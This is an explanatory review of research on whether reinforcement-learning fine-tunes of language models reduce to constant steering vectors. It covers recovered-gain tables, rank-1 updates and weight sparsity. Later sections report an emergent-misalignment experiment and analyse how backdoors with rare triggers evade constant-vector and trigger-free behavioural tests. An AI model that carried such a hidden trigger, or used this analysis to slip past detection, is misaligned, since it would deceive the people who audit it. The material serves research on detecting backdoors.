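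The clearest gaps on GSM8K are for Qwen2.5 Math and the plain Llama, where the vectors fell 6.6 and 6.1 points short. In Sinii and colleagues' table, LoRA closes most of these gaps, leaving 1.1 and 2.3 points, although they write that it always closes the remaining gap. They conclude that the models needed a more targeted adjustment than a constant. That may be right, but a rank-4 LoRA also trains several times as many numbers per layer as a vector does, so the comparison doesn't show whether LoRA does better because its adjustment depends on the input or because it has more parameters. On Llama Instruct, the LoRA did slightly worse than the vectors on both datasets.

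They also take the vectors' success as evidence that the base models already had the reasoning skills. That inference rests on their "working assumption" that a vector can only amplify features the network already has. The assumption is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't test it. They acknowledge that they tried only a narrow range of training settings, and that other tasks or model sizes might need capacity that vectors lack.

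Later runs cover harder problems and a larger model. For these, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained on DeepScaleR, a larger collection of mathematics problems. *Think small*, their poster on the same work, reports average scores on six benchmarks that include problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition.

| Model | Base | Vectors | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.3 | 23.2 | 22.7 |
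| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 26.1 | 42.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 18.1 | 33.9 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 24.8 | 43.3 | 43.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 |

On six of the seven models, the vectors came within a point of full fine-tuning or beat it. On the seventh, the plain Llama, they recovered about 68 percent of the gain. Sinii and colleagues calculate in the conference version of the paper that the vectors add about 0.0016 percent to the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model. The gap on Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B disappeared between the two sets of experiments, which suggests at least some of the earlier shortfall came from the data or the training settings. None of these models is large by current standards, so the results may not hold for the biggest reasoning models.

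Sinii and colleagues trained their vectors on the reward, not to imitate the fully trained model, so equal scores don't show that full fine-tuning itself adds constant vectors. Comparing which problems each method solves, as Meral and colleagues did with image prompts, would be a useful check.

### One layer at a time

Steering vectors trained together, one per layer, are hard to interpret because they act on one another's effects. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* therefore trains a vector at each layer in a separate run and compares the results with training vectors at all layers together. It uses Qwen2.5 Math 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the same six benchmarks as the poster. The scores below come from sampling, in which the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, except for one row that uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

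| Setting | Qwen2.5 Math 7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, sampled | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Base model, greedy | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| One vector, at a well-chosen layer | 40.1 | 24.7 |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 26.4 |

With sampling, no single layer's vector matched the full set of vectors, though one at a well-chosen layer came close. Under greedy decoding, the vectors at several individual layers matched it. The paper infers that one vector can steer the model to the right mechanism but can't by itself reduce the randomness of the model's choices enough.

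Part of the gain from reinforcement learning clearly comes from making outputs that were already likely even more likely, rather than from better reasoning. Switching the Qwen model from sampling to greedy decoding, with no training, raised its score by 10.5 points, or 36 percent of the gap to the fully trained model's sampled score. For Llama, the same switch closed 67 percent of the gap. Greedy decoding may help the trained models too, so these percentages aren't a precise breakdown of the gain.

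The choice of layer matters, sometimes for incidental reasons. On Qwen, vectors at layers 23 and 24 scored about 21, while those at layers 22 and 25 scored 35.5 and 38.2. The paper attributes the low scores to the normalisation of activations at the start of layer 25. Testing only layer 23 would have wrongly suggested that a single vector does little for mathematics.

### The word "To"

The vector at the last layer is the easiest to understand because its effect goes straight to the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final activation into a score for every token. On Qwen, this vector scored 29.4, just over halfway from the sampled base model's score to that of full fine-tuning.

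The vector was closest to the output direction of the token "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37. When the researchers measured how the vector changed token probabilities on 1,000 problems, the largest increases were also for "To", mostly at the first word of the answer.

The vector has this effect at the first word even though it acts at every word. Token probabilities come from exponentials of the scores, so raising one token's score by b changes its probability from p to

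p′ = pe^b / (1 − p + pe^b).

The constant push makes a difference mainly where the word was already plausible. If b is 3, a 20 percent probability of "To" rises to 83 percent, but in the middle of an equation, where "To" might start at 0.01 percent, it rises only to 0.2 percent.

To test whether the word itself mattered, the researchers started the base model's answer with "To" and added no vector. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points under both sampling and greedy decoding, about 75 percent of the last-layer vector's gain. With sampling, this was over a third of the gain from full reinforcement learning. Presumably "To" leads to sentences like "To solve this problem, we first", which the model can already continue.

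The effect was weaker in Llama. Its last-layer vector closed only a modest part of the gap and matched no single token closely. The best matches were forms of "Step" and "final", and the highest cosine similarity was 0.12. Starting the answer with "Step" helped, and under greedy decoding it helped more than the vector did. This is plausibly because the vector is added at every position, so it keeps disturbing the answer after the first word. A change that depended on position would avoid this.

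### Different layers, different routes

The vector one layer earlier works differently. On Qwen, it kept over half of its gain when the researchers added it after the attention step in the final block, where it could affect only the MLP and the output. Adding it to the queries or keys of any one attention head did little, but adding it to the values of one particular head recovered the rest.

That last result sounds as though attention matters, but it doesn't have to. Attention weights α_j for a token sum to 1, so adding the same shift u to every value v_j gives

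sum of α_j(v_j + u) = (sum of α_jv_j) + u.

The shift is the same whichever tokens the model attends to, so adding it to the values is equivalent to adding a constant after attention. A vector trained at that point did as well as the original. Besides "To", this vector promoted line breaks, the markers that open Python comments, and words about the process, such as "calculations" where the model would have written "solution". On Llama, the corresponding vector kept about 70 percent of its gain without attention, and no single head accounted for the rest.

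Vectors from earlier layers are harder to trace because their effects spread out as they pass through the network. One layer later, the shifts they caused at different tokens still pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity to their mean of at least 0.8. The similarity fell in later layers but stayed above 0.3, and it rose again near the output.

The shifts also end up nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at later layers. Because dissimilar vectors can work equally well, the researchers tested whether direction matters by training new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that were forced to be perpendicular to the originals. Neither did as well as the original, so direction matters at those layers. On Qwen, however, the average shifts that reached the end of the network from layers 0 to 26 all had cosine similarities of at least 0.75 with one another, while the last-layer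 vector's similarity to them was only around 0.21. Most layers seem to reach a similar average result in different ways, while the last layer seems to do something simpler.

These findings limit what we can conclude from the success of one vector per layer. On a Qwen 7B model, the full set contains 28 vectors with 100,352 numbers in all. One vector can favour a good opening word while another changes how the model works through the problem. There is good support for the claim that a constant vector at every layer is enough for most of the score, but not for the much stronger claim that reinforcement learning adds only one vector. Inspecting or subtracting a single direction therefore can't be expected to account for the whole change.

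The vectors transfer partly between related models. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* adds the full set trained on one model to a related model, then compares the gain with that from the second model's own vectors. Vectors from the plain Llama gave Llama Instruct 74 percent of the gain from its own vectors, but transfer in the other direction gave only 28 percent. Vectors from Qwen2.5 Math 7B gave the plain Qwen2.5 7B 74 percent, but they made the Instruct version worse. Related models evidently share some of the directions, but a vector's effect also depends on how later layers process it.

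### A direction that works in only one of two models

Backtracking is a case where that response seems to have changed. A reasoning model often abandons a line of thought and tries another, typically after writing "Wait". Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied this behaviour in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Its developers made it by distillation, training Llama 3.1 8B on text written by R1, a larger model that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning. The study is therefore evidence about the behaviour that RLVR produces, but only indirect evidence about what RLVR does to weights.

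The method extends earlier work by Venhoff and colleagues, who made mean-difference vectors from sentences where a model backtracks. Ward and colleagues collected 300 of the reasoning model's answers and had GPT-4o mark each place where the model backtracked. They averaged the activations from roughly 13 to 8 tokens before those places and subtracted the average over all the sampled places. They computed one vector from the reasoning model's activations and another from the base model's activations on the same text. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

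Ward and colleagues found that adding either vector at layer 10 made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. The base model's vector worked about as well as the reasoning model's own. Neither vector made the base model backtrack, so the direction was present before the reasoning training, but adding it caused backtracking only afterward.

Ward and colleagues projected the base model's vector onto the output directions for "wait" and "but" and found no significant boost, so the vector doesn't simply promote "wait" the way the last-layer vector on Qwen promoted "To". It also had a far larger effect on backtracking than the other vectors they tried, including those made from deductive steps and from passages that set up a problem. Random noise had some effect too, so the reasoning model may be fairly easy to make backtrack.

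A fine-tune could produce this pattern by learning when to use an ability that the base model already had. In that case, adding the vector at tokens chosen by a classifier might make the base model backtrack too. But adding the vector throughout an answer includes the right tokens, and the base model still didn't backtrack, so bad timing doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that fine-tuning built new machinery that takes this direction as an input. Under either explanation, fine-tuning did more than add one vector to the base model, because the vector's effect depends on something else that training changed.

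However, the experiment doesn't quite rule out that fine-tuning only adds a constant. A unit in a later layer might pass on only the part of its input above 5. If its input is 0 in the base model and the backtracking vector raises it to 3, the unit outputs nothing. If fine-tuning adds a constant 4 to that input, the unit still outputs nothing on ordinary text, but the backtracking vector now raises its input to 7 and it outputs 2. The model would have gained a new response to the vector even though fine-tuning only added a constant. A direct test would add both the average drift and the backtracking vector to the base model. If the model still didn't backtrack, the case for new machinery would be much stronger.

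Ward and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof from one reasoning model. The direction was present in the activations most of the time, including many places where the model didn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. They think the direction is one of several signals the model combines. Counting "wait" and "hmm" could also miss cases where a base model reconsidered in other words.

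Reasoning training also seems to change how models respond to other directions. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar studied 11 cognitive biases, such as the framing effect, with 470 test items. A fixed direction that controlled these biases in an instruction-tuned model did not transfer cleanly to a reasoning-distilled sibling. This fits Ward and colleagues' account, but the two models differ in more than their reasoning training, and steering at a larger scale might have worked.

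### Training without the answers

Rewarding a model for correct answers can give it new information. In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) removed this source of information by replacing the correct answer to each problem with the most common final answer among 32 to 64 that the model wrote. Answers that matched it earned +1 and the others −1. They trained one constant vector in the MLP of each of 28 layers and kept everything else frozen.

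This works only if the right answer is already the model's favourite. Suppose its probability exceeds that of every other answer by at least Δ. With K possible answers and G attempts, Vakada and colleagues show that the vote is wrong with a probability of at most

(K − 1)e^(−GΔ²/2).

For 10 possible answers, 64 attempts and a lead of 0.5, the bound is about 0.3 percent. For a lead of 0.1, it exceeds 100 percent and so provides no guarantee. If a wrong answer is the most likely one, more attempts make the vote more likely to pick it, and training reinforces the mistake.

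Vakada and colleagues trained and tested on the same 500 problems from MATH. The table compares the voted reward with the usual reward, which uses the correct answers.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 Math 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | 56.0 |
| Vectors, voted answers | 76.7 | 79.5 |
| Vectors, correct answers | 75.5 | 77.3 |
| Full fine-tuning, voted answers | 77.0 | 83.8 |
| Full fine-tuning, correct answers | 87.9 | 85.1 |

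Giving the vectors the correct answers didn't help, so their whole gain could come from the model's own preferences. This is better evidence for elicitation than a high score alone. Simple voting also supports elicitation. Without any training, taking the most common of the plain Qwen model's answers scored 73.4, close to the 76.7 that the trained vectors reached with one answer. For this model, much of the vectors' effect was to make a single attempt as good as a vote. For the Math model, voting scored only 65.5, so training added more.

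Full fine-tuning, by contrast, gained 10.9 points on the plain Qwen model when it had the correct answers. That left the vectors about 12 points behind, with a recovered share of 70 percent. Full fine-tuning may improve reasoning more, or the model may have memorised answers, since it was tested on its training problems. A constant vector is poorly suited to storing 500 unrelated answers. Testing the fully trained models on new problems would distinguish between the two explanations.

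The vectors encode more than a list of answers. When Vakada and colleagues froze them and tested them on 4,500 other MATH problems, accuracy rose from 46.3 to 70.9 percent on the plain model and from 52.5 to 75.4 percent on the Math model.

They also used voted answers to train a rank-1 LoRA with exactly as many parameters as the vectors. It scored 78.8 on the Math model, nearly the same as the vectors, but only 69.3 on the plain model. Input dependence evidently gave no advantage at this size, though the LoRA modified only the attention queries in half of the layers, which may be a poor place to apply it.

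Vakada and colleagues explain such differences by how much of the full gradient a set of trainable numbers gives access to. If the gradient is (3, 4, 0), training only the first entry gives access to a squared length of 9, training only the second gives 16, and training only the third gives 0, though each option trains one number. They show that a small enough step of size η improves the reward by at least η/2 times this accessible squared length. The guarantee covers only one step, but across nine single-layer vectors of equal size, the accessible amount before training had a rank correlation of 0.917 with final accuracy.

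The same procedure gave smaller gains on questions about images and sound. On three of these four benchmarks, the vectors recovered 68 to 77 percent of the gain from full fine-tuning. On the fourth, MathVista, they did better than full fine-tuning, which barely improved on the base model.

Vakada and colleagues looked for shortcuts behind these gains and found some that adding a constant vector could easily produce. On diagram questions, part of the improvement came from writing answers in a form that the scoring program could read. On the sound benchmark, about two thirds of the improvement came from one question template, which involves counting phonemes, the distinct sounds in speech. The trained vectors raised accuracy by 15.1 points on that template and by 1.4 points on everything else, and the smaller gain is within the variation between runs. On MathVista, the steered model answered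 0 to all 49 questions about the difference between two people's ages.

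## Does longer training break the one-vector description?

Whether constant vectors work on mathematics might depend on how long the model is trained. A plausible hypothesis is that early training moves a model along directions it already has, and longer training adds structure that a constant vector can't reproduce.

At the best constant vector, the gradients at all the tokens sum to zero, so any further improvement at that layer has to come from changes that differ between tokens. Full fine-tuning can make both kinds of change from the first step, so it isn't guaranteed to learn the constant vector first. But every example contributes to that vector, so training should usually learn it faster than changes that help on only a few inputs.

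### What checkpoints could show

Researchers could test the hypothesis on checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers often save during training. For each checkpoint, they would measure its drift from the base model, then fit constant vectors and an equal-sized LoRA to imitate it. If the hypothesis is right, the constant share of the drift and the share the vectors recover will both fall as training goes on, and the LoRA's lead over the vectors will grow. If all three stay level through a long run, the hypothesis is wrong for that run.

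Suppose that after 200 steps the constant part of the drift has squared length 9 and the input-dependent part has an average squared length of 1. After 2,000 steps, both are 16. The constant share has fallen from 0.9 to 0.5, even though the constant part has grown. The share can be even lower for the change between the two checkpoints. If the constant part kept its direction, its length grew from 3 to 4, so its change has squared length 1. If the new input-dependent changes are perpendicular to the old ones, their squared length averages 15. The constant share of the change is then 1/16, or about 0.06.

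An update can change direction during training and still end up as one vector. If training adds (1, 0) on every input in the first half of a run and (0, 1) on every input in the second, the total is (1, 1) on every input, which is still one vector. Several studies track whether an update changes direction during training, but their results can't show whether it varies between inputs.

*Sparsity Curse* (2026) followed a series of checkpoints from PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and found that accuracy fluctuated instead of rising steadily, so a recovered share calculated at one unusually good or bad checkpoint could suggest a trend that isn't there.

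The studies of long training runs discussed below mostly measured weights. None fitted steering vectors to successive checkpoints, so they provide only indirect evidence about the hypothesis.

### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after reinforcement learning. They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. The fraction of unchanged weights, which they call update sparsity, was 68.5 to 96 percent after reinforcement learning, compared with 6 to 15 percent after supervised fine-tuning.

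In one run with the PRIME algorithm, update sparsity fell slowly during training and levelled off at around 80 percent. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for over 20 times as many steps, about 8,000, and its update sparsity was 86 percent. Mukherjee and colleagues conjecture that the length of training matters mainly early on. The comparison is weak because the two runs used different models and algorithms. R1-Zero is much larger than the 7-billion-parameter PRIME model, and larger models in the same family tended to have sparser updates.

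Rounding also affects these numbers. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format too coarse to record a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains how small changes to nearly all the weights can therefore show up as changes to only a few stored values. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes. At a typical step size of 0.000003, that takes about 26 steps in the same direction. Training software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, so the steps can accumulate until the stored value changes. Sparsity can therefore fall during a run simply because more weights have had time to cross the threshold.

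*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted the changed weights again, using a tolerance proportional to each weight's size. A fixed tolerance of 0.00001 would miss a 9 percent change to a weight of 0.0001. Five of the models in the paper started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. Two of them came from ProRL, a project that trained for over 3,000 steps. In those two, 38.4 and 36.3 percent of the weights were unchanged, compared with 45.5 to 53.8 percent in the other three. This fits the idea that longer training changes more weights, although the ProRL runs also used a wider mix of tasks.

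When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that storing weights in 32 bits removed most of it without improving performance. The sparsity near 80 percent therefore depends partly on the number format and learning rate, and isn't a natural limit on what reinforcement learning changes.

In a run that Zhu and colleagues tracked, the rows and columns with the most changes at step 240 still had the most at step 1,200, while the total number of changed weights grew. So later training seems to have filled in an existing pattern. This is only weak evidence against a separate later stage, because the same weights can change in very different ways.

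The sparsity of an update doesn't determine whether it adds the same vector for every input. If one entry of a matrix's input is always 1, changing only the column that multiplies that entry does add the same vector every time. But changing only the diagonal of a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, which is 0.025 percent of its weights, can add vectors in as many directions as the inputs have.

### Full rank, but few useful directions

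Mukherjee and colleagues also measured the rank of the updates and found that it averaged 99.2 to 99.8 percent of the maximum. Numerical rank counts every direction in which the update is nonzero, however small its effect, so a nearly full rank does not rule out an account based on a few directions.

Rounding alone can raise the rank. A matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank 1 because the second row is twice the first. If rounding turns the 1 into 0, the rows become (0, 2) and (2, 4), which are no longer proportional, so the rank is 2. The same can happen in a large matrix when rounding erases its smallest changes.

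Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, tested how much of the update a model needs. They split each matrix's update into perpendicular pieces,

ΔW = σ_1u_1v_1^T + σ_2u_2v_2^T + …,

where the strengths σ_i run from largest to smallest and the vectors u_i and v_i have length 1. They kept only the first piece, stretched it to the size of the whole update, and added it to the base model. The resulting models had an average relative accuracy of 99.17 percent.

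Relative accuracy here is the rank-1 model's score divided by the fully trained model's score. Cai and colleagues describe their result as recovering over 99 percent of the gains, but the share of the gain that the rank-1 model recovers is a different measure. If the base model scores 60, the fully trained model 80 and the rank-1 model 78, the relative accuracy is 97.5 percent but the recovered share is 90 percent.

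In a model trained with the algorithm DAPO, the first piece had only 19.3 percent of the update's norm (a measure of its total size), so restoring the full norm means multiplying that piece by about five. Performance peaked at about 0.7 of the full norm, which is still more than three times the piece's natural strength. The first piece therefore doesn't contain most of the update, and the experiment doesn't show that it would be enough without stretching.

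A better explanation is that many pieces have similar effects on behaviour, so strengthening one can make up for removing the others. When Cai and colleagues tested other pieces one at a time, several of the larger ones also improved reasoning substantially, though less than the first. Other pieces may do very little, either because activations rarely point along their input direction v_i or because later layers barely respond to their output direction u_i. An update can therefore contain thousands of directions numerically even though only a few matter for the task.

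Rank-1 reconstruction reached relative accuracies of only 2.5 and 1.5 percent on models trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and distillation, respectively. Cai and colleagues take this as evidence that reinforcement learning produces a simpler update, but accuracy this low suggests that the intervention broke the model, not just that it lost what training had added. The same base model scored about 62 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, after only 5 percent of a reinforcement learning run. Cai and colleagues report an average norm of 10.75 for the supervised update and 0.01 for the reinforcement learning (DAPO) update. Putting all of that larger norm into one direction could damage a model even if the original update worked well, so testing the rank-1 updates at several strengths would make the comparison fairer.

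### The rank-1 part over time

On mathematics, Cai and colleagues found that a rank-1 model, which keeps only one piece of the update, scored slightly below the full model early in training and matched it later. They suggest that the early gradients are scattered and settle into a stable direction as training continues. If longer training had added structure in new directions, the rank-1 model should have fallen further behind.

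Their self-play experiment had less clear-cut results. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to play Kuhn poker, a simplified version of poker, against itself, and measured its win rate against another language model and its score on MATH-500.

| Share of training completed | Poker wins, full update | Poker wins, rank 1 | MATH-500, full update | MATH-500, rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 52% | 51% |
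| 40% | 43% | 44% | 64% | 64% |
| 60% | 52% | 52% | 68% | 68% |
| 80% | 61% | 59% | 73% | 71% |
| 100% | 65% | 62% | 77% | 77% |

The rank-1 model's largest deficit in poker came at the end of training. Three points could easily be chance, so this is hardly evidence for the hypothesis, but it suggests that rank-1 updates don't always become better substitutes late in training.

Cai and colleagues also report that the main output direction u_1 changes in a nearly straight line as accuracy rises. Their average R², the proportion of the variation in accuracy that a fitted line explains, was 0.914. This number alone is weak evidence because each direction has thousands of entries, and the fitting procedure sets their weights. With far fewer checkpoints than entries, the same procedure fits even random vectors almost perfectly.

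Their forecasts are more convincing. They used the first 40 percent of a run to predict the final rank-1 update, then tested a model with the predicted update on six benchmarks.

| Algorithm | Score at 40% of training | With predicted update | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 46.30 | 53.31 | 53.38 |
| GRPO | 45.30 | 49.42 | 51.52 |
| RLOO | 46.44 | 48.52 | 50.82 |

The forecast achieved about 99 percent of the remaining gain for DAPO, 66 percent for GRPO and 47 percent for RLOO. The early part of DAPO training therefore contained nearly everything needed to predict the later improvement. For the other two runs, the shortfall could come from later changes that the early direction doesn't capture, or from errors in the forecast.

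These runs also weren't especially long. Cai and colleagues stopped training when the average reward failed to improve for five steps in a row. A run designed to keep improving for thousands of steps might behave differently.

### A rank-1 update still has gates

The stretched rank-1 update is a gated vector, like a rank-1 LoRA. Its gate is v_1·h, where h is the input to the matrix. Cai and colleagues applied a separate update to each of many matrices, so their rank-1 model has many separate gates.

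The less an update's gate varies across inputs, the closer the update is to a constant. Researchers could replace v_1·h at each matrix with its average across inputs and test the model again. If late checkpoints kept their accuracy, that would be direct evidence that the updates act as constants. If they lost much of their accuracy, the input dependence would matter, even though each matrix needed only one direction.

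Some of the behaviour seems like something a constant vector could produce. When Cai and colleagues gave the base model the first 20 tokens of the rank-1 model's answer, roughly its first sentence, the base model approached the fully trained model's performance. The words that reinforcement learning favoured included openings such as "Alright" and "Let", much like the "To" that a last-layer vector promoted on Qwen. Others, such as "But" and "Wait", signal a change of direction mid-answer. A constant vector can promote these where they are already plausible, but a gate could promote them more selectively.

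### Where the updates fall

Mukherjee and colleagues found that training changed fairly consistent sets of weights. In two runs that differed only in random seed, about 60 percent of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37 percent expected by chance. They then trained only the weights that had changed in a PRIME run and froze the rest. The new model scored 72.2 percent on MATH-500, compared with 69.8 percent for the original. These results do not establish that the weights form a special reasoning circuit.

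In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) chose 1 percent of a model's weights at random and trained only those with reinforcement learning. They repeated this with 20 random subsets on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, using mathematics tasks and a task that involved sorting lists of names. Training only the chosen weights worked as well as training every weight, or better, for nearly all the subsets, even though any two subsets had almost no weights in common.

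To see how this can happen, suppose a model's answers depend on the sum of a million weights. Raising every weight by 0.000001 raises the sum by 1, and so does raising any 10,000 of them by 0.0001. Likewise, the successful runs that trained 1 percent of the weights used a learning rate 100 times higher than full training. More generally, if behaviour depends on a modest number of combinations of weights, adjusting a large random subset of the weights can probably change all of those combinations.

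Adewuyi and colleagues estimated that the gradients on the sorting task had an effective rank of about 44, meaning that about 44 directions account for nearly all of their variation. They point out that this is compatible with the nearly full rank that Mukherjee and colleagues measured, because that was a different measure, applied to the total update instead of the gradients. But the effective rank doesn't explain how many weights the model needed. Performance fell sharply when they trained only 0.01 percent of the weights, which in the smaller model is about 49,000, over a thousand times the effective rank.

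The models were small, the runs lasted only 100 to 150 steps, and training on random subsets collapsed more often than full training. Longer runs on harder tasks may require training more weights. Even so, the result undermines the inference that a skill is stored in the weights that training changed, since training other weights would have worked too.

Zhu and colleagues rearranged and rotated the weights in two layers of a 4-billion-parameter model without changing what the model computed. In those two layers, the overlap between the locations of updates in the altered and unaltered models fell to chance, while it stayed high in the other layers. The location of updates therefore depends partly on how the weights represent a computation, not only on the computation itself.

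Which weights are trained does seem to affect how easily a model learns. When Zhu and colleagues trained only the half of the weights that contribute most to each matrix's strongest directions, the model learned slowly and performed worse. Training mainly small weights and those outside the strongest directions, about 70 percent of the total, closely followed full training. This is compatible with the finding about a random 1 percent of weights, because a random 1 percent will include many such weights. Neither finding shows whether the resulting change to activations is constant, because training different sets of weights can produce the same constant change.

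### Can prolonged training add new abilities?

Liu, Diao and colleagues argue in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. Their runs covered mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical. According to Cai and colleagues' summary of that work, reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to succeed on a single attempt but doesn't directly improve its ability to reason.

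Even sampling the base model many times may not settle the dispute. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A base model that solves a problem with probability p = 0.001 per attempt would fail all k = 256 attempts about 77 percent of the time. So even if it fails every attempt, a sceptic can still attribute the trained model's success to elicitation.

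However, counting any correct answer as proof of ability can make the base model look too capable. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would also have p = 0.001 and, by the same calculation, would get at least one right answer 23 percent of the time. Checking the reasoning as well as the answer would reduce this problem, as would using tasks whose answers are hard to guess.

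A long run of reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems that gave it almost no signal at the start, by first improving it on easier ones. This addresses a further objection to the claim of new abilities, which is that reinforcement learning gets no signal from a problem the model never solves. Suppose a hard problem needs two steps, and the model gets each right 1 percent of the time, independently. It solves the whole problem about once in 10,000 attempts, so a batch of 16 attempts will almost never contain a success. If training on easier problems raises each step's success rate to 50 percent, the model solves the whole problem 25 percent of the time, and a batch of 16 contains at least one success about 99 percent of the time. Training can then reinforce the full solution.

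Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition, because the base model already had a very small chance of success. The improvement would matter a great deal in practice. But it wouldn't show that the fine-tune needed more than a constant vector, since adding the same vector might improve both steps. Similarly, if training only makes familiar solutions more frequent, that doesn't show that a constant vector is enough, because the changes that training makes might still depend on the input.

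Zhu and colleagues included a ProRL model in their study of how training changes the main directions of the weight matrices. Even after its long training run, these directions and their strengths barely changed. This is evidence that the training did not restructure the whole network, but smaller changes could still add new, input-dependent behaviour.

Researchers could test the hypothesis more directly by fitting constant vectors and an equal-sized LoRA to each of the released ProRL models, then comparing the two on problems that the starting model failed hundreds of times. The hypothesis would have good support if the LoRA's advantage were much larger on those problems than on familiar ones, and larger than in a shorter run from the same starting model.

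### Training back and forth

Supervised runs make it easier to study training order, because researchers can switch the data partway through. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment this way by training Qwen2.5 14B Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They also tried the reverse pattern. They used both a single rank-1 LoRA and rank-32 LoRAs throughout the model.

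The order of training at first seemed to matter a lot. After the model had become misaligned, five training steps on 40 safe examples in total greatly reduced its misaligned answers. It then stayed aligned even when trained on risky advice again. This could suggest that the earlier training had left some lasting structure that protected the model.

But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again after realignment. They saw similar trends with medical advice. Most of the apparent protection therefore came from this difference between the datasets, and someone comparing checkpoints before and after the switch would have mistaken it for an effect of training order.

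They also tested whether a turn in the adapter's path predicted a change in behaviour. At each step t, they compared the adapter's vectors with those five steps earlier and later, using the cosine similarity between

v_(t−5) − v_t and v_(t+5) − v_t.

A value of −1 means the vector is moving in a straight line, and +1 means it has reversed direction. Turner and colleagues had previously linked a sharp turn to the onset of misalignment. Rao and colleagues saw a spike near step 200 in the first phase, but it didn't match the change in misaligned answers. Later phases had many peaks and troughs, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

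This evidence comes from one base model and measures behaviour on only eight questions, but it is a useful warning about checkpoint studies. The rank-1 adapter remained a gated vector at every step, however much its direction changed. To find out whether longer training made its effect less constant, researchers would have to measure how its gate varied across inputs at each checkpoint.

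## What happens when the learned behaviour depends on context?

Fine-tuning can teach a model to act one way in certain contexts and another way everywhere else. The clearest example is a backdoor, which people usually plant on purpose and which is activated by a trigger such as a particular phrase. Context-conditional behaviour is a broader category that includes any learned behaviour whose frequency depends on the prompt, even if nobody chose the trigger. An example is a model that gives harmful advice mainly when a question mentions boats.

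A steering vector is the same whether or not the trigger is there, so it seems a poor match for this kind of behaviour.

### The constant share of a gated drift

Suppose the trigger appears in a fraction p of inputs, and the fine-tune adds the same drift d to each of them and nothing to the rest. The average drift is then μ = pd, with squared length p²‖d‖². The average squared length of the drifts is p‖d‖². Dividing gives

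constant share = p²‖d‖² / (p‖d‖²) = p.

If a trigger appears in 1 percent of inputs, the constant share is 1 percent, even though a single direction describes the whole fine-tune. Adding the average drift to the base model would shift each input by only a hundredth of d, which would probably do nothing. Multiplying the average by 100 restores d but applies it to every input, including those without the trigger.

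The fraction p depends on the test set, so the same fine-tune has a constant share of 0.5 if half the test prompts contain the trigger and 1 if they all do. If none do, every drift is zero, the formula gives 0/0, and the test cannot detect the backdoor. If the trigger is a topic that comes up in 1 percent of prompts, a random sample of 100 prompts will miss it 37 percent of the time. If the trigger is a secret phrase, ordinary prompts will almost never contain it.

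A backdoor can also hide behind a high constant share. Suppose the fine-tune adds a vector b of length 1 to every input, perhaps for a friendlier tone, and a perpendicular vector d of length 3 to the 1 percent with the trigger. The constant share is

(1 + 0.01² × 9) / (1 + 0.01 × 9) ≈ 0.92.

This looks very much like a steering vector, but nearly all of the backdoor is in the remaining 8 percent.

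### Backdoors in practice

Behavioural tests without the trigger miss most backdoors. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) tested 75 backdoored models on 1,000 trigger-free prompts each. Fifty-nine of the models never gave the response they had learned for the trigger, and none gave it more than five times.

Training sets often contain more triggers than a deployed model would see. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes backdoors trained with the trigger in about 5 percent of examples. An equal number of examples were near misses, which paired a prompt similar to a triggering one with an ordinary answer. Near misses teach the model which prompts should not set off the behaviour. An ideal gated drift would have a constant share of 0.05 on that training set.

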